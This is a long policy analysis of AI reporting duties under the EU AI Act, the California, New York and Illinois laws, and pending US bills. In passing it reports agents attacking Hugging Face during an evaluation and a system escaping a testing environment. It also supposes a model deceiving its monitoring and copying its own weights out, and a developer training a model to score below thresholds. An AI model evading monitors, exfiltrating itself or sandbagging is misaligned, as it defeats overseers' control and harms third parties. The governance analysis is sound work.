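Voluntary promises put little pressure on developers. One developer's policy says the company "aims to" share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, a promise it could keep without ever sending a report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the policy half marks on this point and calls the language vague.

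### How the reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues would work

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that reporting should make governments, companies and experts more aware of large-scale risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give regulators enough visibility to respond to new risks. It sorts the information into three categories and decides who receives it according to how commercially sensitive it is. Ten people from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, where Kolt did the work, wrote the paper, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept.

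| Category | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, including computing power, data and methods; present and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
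| Mitigations | Methods of making models behave as intended; safeguards against misuse; security standards; staff and customer screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

For cybersecurity, only the government would learn which datasets, hardware and data centres a developer used, but competitors and outside experts would also see evidence that a model can find flaws, write malware or copy itself. The scheme therefore protects commercial secrets more closely than evidence of danger. That seems the wrong way round for the most hazardous findings, though developers may restrict those to some government bodies. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes further for biology by proposing three tiers of detail, because describing how a model could help make a weapon might itself give people ideas.

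Only developers that share information would receive it from the others, which rewards joining and prevents free riding. The government recipients would need secure information handling, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different reports to different agencies, such as cyber findings to a cybersecurity body.

They ask whether developers should have to report a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a capability threshold, but they do not choose. A report on "upcoming" training runs, however, would come before the model exists. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants developers to report the early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them, and before deployment.

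The scheme can start voluntarily and later become law. At first, companies could report embarrassing incidents to other developers and experts anonymously, though trusted government bodies would still know their names. They could also pay a deposit on joining and earn it back by reporting in good faith. A law could add protection from liability, funding for the agencies, approved auditors, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Under the proposal, developers would begin by reporting more than the law requires, and legislators would then build on the parts that suit them.

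Some of these proposals have since been carried out. The five leading US developers have testing agreements with CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The June order added the voluntary 30-day window. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as sources of non-public reports to regulators about internal use. The text of the White House framework is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes protection from liability or sharing between companies. The proposal for well-resourced agencies has had much less success in the United States.

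### Too many reports and too few readers

A vague duty to report may bring in more reports than officials can handle. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies afraid of liability will send in everything, and they cite the CyberTipline, the US channel for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing its reports. Even good warnings need checking. When outside security firms and Anthropic reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious, 90.6% turned out to be real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If a report is confidential, a false alarm takes up some hours of officials' time but does not frighten the public or the markets. Apollo Research's scheme also helps by sorting early signs into graded zones, so that a developer can report a warning sign without declaring an emergency, though this means more reports to read.

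The United States has few people to read what companies disclose. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill in the House would give it $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer notes that recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The system card comparison is suggestive at best, because companies decide what to include.

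The agency has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, the third head to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By November the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, according to an AP story carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Independence was one of the four qualities Kolt and colleagues wanted in a recipient.

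The staffing objection is strong against any scheme that sends long technical files to CAISI today. It is weaker against a short notice that a model with a certain capability exists, which one competent official could read and pass on in a day. Refusing to report until the agency is ready would also remove one of the better arguments for funding it. A government could share the work with a better-staffed ally, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked both companies not to give new models to the British institute until US authorities had tested them.

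Officials may also understand a warning and still not act on it. Fall reportedly knew the technical capabilities of Anthropic's newest models, and his office seems to have tested them days before the export-control directive took them offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came from a contest among people close to the president. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

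OpenAI presented GPT-5.6's capabilities to U.S. officials before launch and, at their request, first released the model only to a vetted group. This kept it from most attackers for a while, but also from other defenders, and it did not fix any vulnerable systems. The Federation of American Scientists says defensive action is lacking because no agency is clearly responsible for responding to a given kind of AI threat. This problem is worst in biology. According to War on the Rocks, companies and government have no established channel for sharing information about biological capabilities, so a developer that wanted to report a dangerous one early would first have to work out whom to contact.

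## Which laws require developers to notify authorities, and when?

Several laws now require developers to send certain reports to a named authority. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. No federal law in the United States requires a developer to report an unreleased model, although several bills are pending in Congress.

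None of these laws sets a deadline for developers to tell an authority what a new internal model can do. The closest requirement is the states' quarterly summary of the risks of internal use. Most other duties begin when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power, releases a model or discovers an incident. How early an authority learns of a model therefore depends mainly on which event triggers the duty to report.

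### The federal rule of 2023

The United States briefly had an earlier reporting trigger than any of these. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required a company to report to the federal government if it was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing power used to train a model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, including the power to demand information.

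President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Because the duty applied as soon as a company intended to train such a model, officials could have known about the model months before it existed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on any covered training run a company planned for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

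Biden's reporting rule is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 operations survives in state law. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Biden's order, and California and New York use the same figure. The states did not copy the duty to report a training run, so a developer that passes the threshold in California becomes subject to the law but doesn't have to tell anyone.

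### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their computers before training begins, so they usually know in advance whether a model will cross it. A model trained with 10^26 operations at a constant rate passes the threshold a tenth of the way through training.

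In the notification, the developer has to show only that the model meets the criterion. The developer can hardly describe the model's capabilities at that stage, because nobody knows them yet.

Authorities get fuller information through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signers of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance in other ways.

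Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework describing their general procedures, and a Model Report setting out a particular model's capabilities and evaluation results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the Model Report must also describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. So the Commission's AI Office would learn something about internal use, but only when the developer places the model on the market. After that, the developer must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to more tools. The developer judges what is material, and a series of small changes could add up to a large one without any update.

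Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model "on the market". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that this can include internal use. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes the developer's own use. Staff normally use a model with tools and connections to company computers, which makes it part of such a system. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could claim that this exclusion covers its internal work.

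If the paper's reading is right, a Model Report should be due when serious internal use begins. But the paper also concludes that regulators would mainly receive the general framework for internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer that reads the rules narrowly can hold back its Model Report until release.

### The template the states share

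California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to the California law than the original was. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026.

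All three laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that sells nothing can therefore fall outside these duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has not released a model and presumably earns far less than $500 million, so it would not have to report on its internal use of models, however powerful they became.

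California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a developer can send a model to CAISI for testing without publishing anything. The exception is less clear for early partners. Companies in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. If they were mainly evaluating the model, no report was due yet, but if they were mainly using it to scan their own software, a report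 was arguably already due.

California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models every three months. Under California's law, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, but in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

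Under the state laws, the main routine source of information about unreleased models is developers' summaries of their own risk assessments, which may contain little detail. Developers do not have to list their models, give test scores or state when staff began using a new model. Their published frameworks must explain how they review their assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines "extensively".

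The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries must cover. It includes only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that makes human hackers far more effective doesn't clearly fit, because a person is directing the attack. A developer could arguably leave this risk out of its quarterly summary, even though it was a large part of the worry about Mythos Preview.

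California's law allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government, but the clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law allows officials to share both incident reports and summaries. If a quarterly summary contained the first sign of a dangerous model, New York would have clearer authority to warn the federal government.

New York also created a register of large developers. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement does not list models,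 and the law covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that only California staff use, on computers outside New York. The office's power to make rules may eventually matter more than the register, because the office can consider further reporting requirements and might require developers to report each new internal model.

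Illinois also requires a disclosure statement and is the first state to require independent audits. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, a large developer must have its compliance audited every year and publish a redacted report. An auditor could notice that a quarterly summary had left out an important model, and California and New York have no one in that role. The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

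### Incidents and penalties

Deadlines are shortest after something has gone wrong.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline after an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
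| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists who receives reports in Illinois, and a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the penalties. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

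California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by investigating at length.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole an unreleased model and secretly used it without injuring anyone, neither law would require the developer to report the theft. A developer that has signed the EU's Code would have five days to report the same theft. This is a much better rule, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model.

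The states do require developers to report one kind of incident even if it injures no one. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Assuming the damage stayed well below $1 billion, this clause is the only plausible basis on which California could have required a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so if the clause applied, it had until 4 August to tell California. Under New York's rule, had it been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July. But OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the clause did not apply, since the agents were attacking a third party during a cyber evaluation.

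### Which event should start the duty?

Computing power is the earliest trigger, because a developer knows the planned total before training starts. The figure is also hard to dispute, but it is a crude guide to danger and becomes cruder as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year. Matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, which is below the states' threshold. After about three years and four months, it would fall below the EU's threshold too. Anticipating this problem, California lawmakers required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

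A model's release is public, so authorities can easily observe it, but it gives them no advance notice. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are never released.

A capability threshold would suit notification best, since officials mostly want to know when a model can do something dangerous. The EU criterion is formally about capability, but in practice notification depends mostly on a presumption based on computing power. The state laws require large developers to describe their own thresholds, but not to notify anyone when a model crosses one. If lawmakers added such a duty, the developer would still choose and run the tests, and could train a model to score below the threshold. Two companies with different thresholds might also report the same ability months apart.

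Incidents are the clearest evidence of danger, but the state laws require developers to report them only after someone has suffered serious harm, except under a narrow clause on deception.

Requiring notification when internal use begins would address the problem most directly, because that is when a developer starts to rely on a model that outsiders cannot see. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that internal use may have no clear starting date, since staff can move gradually from experimenting with a model to depending on it. The paper discusses two alternative triggers. The first is how the model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it has access to sensitive systems. This is well targeted, but officials would depend on the company's own description. The second is how much computing power the company uses to run the model, which is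 easier to verify but may not track the risk.

The objection about dates is weaker than it seems, since Anthropic, for instance, could date broad staff access to Mythos Preview to a single day. A law could use computing power to determine which models it covers and require developers to notify authorities once staff have broad access. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Either proposal would prevent developers from waiting until the end of the quarter to report a new model.

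### One model under each law

The table uses example dates to show how the laws differ for a hypothetical large developer with staff in California, New York and Illinois and customers in Europe. On 1 December 2027, the developer starts to train a model that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. It finishes on 1 March 2028, lets staff use the model from 15 March and releases it on 1 June. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of March, June, September and December. The table assumes that the laws stay as they are and that the developer reads the EU rules narrowly.

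| Law | Before 15 March | 15 March to 31 May | On 1 June | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of 2023, had it survived | Training plans and security measures | Results of red-team tests | Nothing extra | The same reports |
| EU AI Act | By 15 December, notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing about this model | Model Report | Perhaps the notice, but no Model Report |
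| California SB 53 | Nothing about this model | Summary of internal-use risk on 31 March, if the assessment is ready | Public transparency report | Quarterly summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Company's name, owners and contacts | The same summary | Public transparency report | Quarterly summaries, if the model operates partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company's disclosure statement | A periodic summary | Public transparency report | Periodic summaries and a yearly audit of the company |

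The developer notifies the EU first, three months before internal use begins and 169 days before release, but the notice contains little more than the model's size. California may receive a summary of the developer's assessment on 31 March, 16 days after internal use begins. If the assessment is not finished by then, the next summary is due on 30 June, four weeks after public release. No law in force guarantees that any authority will receive the model's test results before 1 June, though the revoked federal rule would have done so.

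The sooner a developer releases a model after internal use begins, the less likely it is to file a quarterly summary before the public sees the model. If filing dates are unrelated to a model's timetable, a 91-day cycle has an 86% chance of producing a summary during the 78 days between internal use and release in this example. For Mythos Preview, which was announced 42 days after staff first used it, the chance would have been 46%.

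An incident would make reports due sooner. Suppose that on 10 April the developer discovers that the model has deceived the monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside computer, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have to notify New York and Illinois by 13 April, the EU by 15 April and California by 25 April.

The last column is the relevant one for a model like Model 2. The public learned of that model because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to publishing Risk Reports. In California such a commitment can have legal force, since a large developer can be penalized for not following its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise little in their frameworks.

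### Why an authority may not know what to ask for

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies a deeper difficulty that it calls circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its powers, then demands information about it, checks whether the company has complied, and punishes violations. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To show that the law applies, it needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do, and how the company uses it, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

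When a model has been released, customers, researchers and journalists can supply the first facts a regulator needs to use its powers. These sources are missing for an internal model. The paper's clearest example is a US Senate bill that would allow the Department of Energy to request a developer's code, training data and weights, but only if officials already knew the company was covered. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duties, without officials noticing.

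The argument is weaker for the best-known companies. The state laws apply to a developer once it has trained any model above the threshold, and officials can learn from a released model that its maker is covered. The developer must then submit summaries and incident reports without being asked, and the state can penalise a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. But the regulator has no independent way to find out whether a summary omits a model.

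The circle is much harder to break for a company that has released nothing. New York's register helps a little, since an unregistered developer is breaking the law whether or not anyone has asked it for information, but the register depends on companies coming forward. An employee may be the only person able to alert the authorities. California bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage risks if they report a serious danger, and Kodama and Chen point out that all California-based employees are protected if they report a violation of SB 53. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

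A modest change would be to require every developer, known or unknown to officials, to list each internal model above the threshold and the date when staff first had broad access to it. Officials would then know which model to ask about. A false or missing entry would also be easier to prove than a misleading risk summary, because it concerns a plain fact that many employees would know.

### Filings and enforcement so far

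The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so neither state has penalised anyone under them. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. California has required large developers to file internal-use summaries since the beginning of 2026, but the filings are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents, which will provide the first official figures. The law does not require the reports to include the number of internal-use summaries or which companies sent them. New York's first annual report is due a year later. Penalties in California should be easier to observe than filings, because the Attorney General must bring a civil action to recover them.

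## What would the bills before the US Congress require?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so US developers' only binding reporting duties still come from state and EU rules. Two House bills would add federal duties. Senators have negotiated another bill but have not published its text, and Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

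| Proposal | Must a developer report before release? | Does the duty reach internal models? | Who receives the report? | What can the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, but publishing on release day is enough | Yes, through a risk summary every three months and outside evaluations | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Order new assessments, or temporarily halt development, release or internal use |
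| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Only if the model shows a listed danger, and then within 7 days | Yes, on the same terms | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | Share the report and act against the danger, but not halt the model |
| Senate draft, as reported | Commerce could ask for proof of reasonable precautions | Unclear, since the reported powers concern release | Commerce secretary | Block a release, subject to challenge in court |
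| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Developers would publish reports on new models | Probably, through periodic outside evaluations | Commerce Department | Ask a federal judge to halt the model |

The Great American AI Act is missing from the table because the FRONTIER Act has in effect replaced it on this subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act with four colleagues on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. The same six members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the earlier draft's twice-yearly audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and its three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI.

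### Prospects in December 2026

Neither House bill has come near a vote. By September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. Senate talks moved faster at first. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The talks then stalled, and by 29 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce one before the midterm elections.

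Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's office promises comprehensive AI legislation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a reporting law will need Republican support. The Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and took part in the autumn talks, says he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

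### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use, and sorts their developers by size.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Public report on each new model at release; incidents within 72 hours |
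| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

The release report gives officials no advance notice, because the developer may publish it when it releases the model. A useful exception applies when a developer gives a model to partners under confidentiality for security reasons. The developer can then delay publication, but only if it sends the report to Commerce by the time the partners get access. Companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public announcement. Under this rule, Commerce would have had a full report by the time those companies got access, unless they were mainly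 evaluating the model.

For a model that never leaves the company, officials would depend on the quarterly summary and the outside evaluator. The summary has the same weakness as in California, since the developer need not list its models or give test scores. The evaluator is a better source because it would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to report to Commerce at least every six months. If new capabilities invalidated its earlier finding of adequate safety, it would have seven days to send a further report. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring notice of a new internal capability, but it applies only to the very largest developers and only when the evaluator's earlier finding no longer holds.

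The bill's biggest improvement on state law is its definition of an incident, which would include theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody were hurt. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. Under this bill, it would probably have had to tell Commerce by 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Rep. Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of event that should not stay secret.

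The size tests leave gaps. As under the state laws, a company with little revenue would not owe quarterly summaries, however much it spent. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would be a mistake if training keeps getting more efficient.

The Commerce secretary could immediately suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a preliminary judgement that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too close. The order would last at most 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable, and the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Each violation would carry a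 penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The House bill of 25 June is a separate measure, which LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) entry lists as H.R. 9477, with a single Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes his argument that officials need this information to act quickly when a powerful system goes wrong.

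The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous abilities as well as incidents. A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also have to report a model that speeds up AI research without prompting, if it believes the consequences for security could be serious. These rules would apply whether or not the model had been released. If Anthropic recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability on 24 February, when staff got broad access, it would have had to report by 3 March under the bill, 26 days before the first firmly dated account of its private warnings.

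This is the only proposal that would make a capability the trigger for notice, which is what officials most need. Its weakness is that it could miss secret internal models. The Commerce secretary would have 180 days to set thresholds and designate the models and developers that the law covers. If officials designate models by name, they cannot designate one they have never heard of. A general threshold that developers must apply to themselves would avoid this, but agreeing on one could take years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that officials still have not settled what counts as a reportable incident under a cyber law that Congress passed in 2022.

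Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of imminent or continuing serious harm. It could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. But no government could use a report to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or prevent a risk to security or public safety. This limit would give companies less reason to avoid looking for problems. It would also mean that Commerce could warn a water company about a model's abilities but would gain no power to stop the developer from using the model.

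### The Senate draft

The Senate negotiators were Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic harm. Reuters based its report on aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

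A power to request proof is weaker than a duty to report, because the secretary must know which developer to ask and when. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, which would partly solve this, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

### Anthropic's draft

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a 16 October Politico report that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish their findings, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome of the review.

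An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

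Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. A comparison of the two supports that last judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree first. The draft also covers fewer risks, since chemical and nuclear weapons appear only in the House bill. The 72-hour deadline in the House bill starts when the evaluator concludes that the danger is imminent. In Anthropic's version, as reported, it starts when the assessment is complete, so an evaluator who found something alarming halfway through might not have to report it yet.

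Anthropic replies that its bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require independent evaluation. A better argument for involving a judge is that it would make it harder for officials to use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks while the two were in open conflict. Involving a judge would protect Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. It may add little delay, because federal judges can grant temporary orders within days when the evidence is ready.

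The draft seems narrower than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. Khan describes that framework as a testing regime, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that fail. A failed test is a much lower bar for intervention than an imminent disaster.

Anthropic's version may go further than the FRONTIER Act in two ways. It would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and the House bill would not. The June framework also covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the draft keeps that rule, it could cover a company that has a large research budget but sells nothing.

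### A test is only as strong as the tester

In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. The law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the agency has three teams, each needing 15 days per model, so it can test six models in time. If developers submit nine in the same week, three can be legally released without a completed test. With two teams, that number rises to five. Developers could even cause the shortage by submitting models together or giving testers access late. Removing the deadline would solve this, but a slow agency could then delay a release indefinitely, which amounts to the veto that OpenAI's plan withholds. More staff would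 let the agency test more models before the deadline without giving it that power.

The same problem would affect a proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office that includes an evaluation programme for advanced AI and an "obligation to participate". The FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators instead, but the largest developers would not have to be assessed until a year after Commerce first licenses an evaluator with room for a client. If no suitable firm applies for a licence, they would never have to be assessed. Khan thinks government evaluators might be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

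### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws, and states could lose reports they now receive. Supporters want one national standard so that companies do not have to learn several sets of definitions, and Rep. Obernolte's office has published a co-sponsor's warning about a "fifty-state patchwork". Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with weaker ones. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the June draft within hours, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

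For reporting in particular, the FRONTIER Act would replace most of what it removed.

| State duty | Federal replacement |
|---|---|
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk, to California or New York | The same summary, to Commerce and to state attorneys general who opt in |
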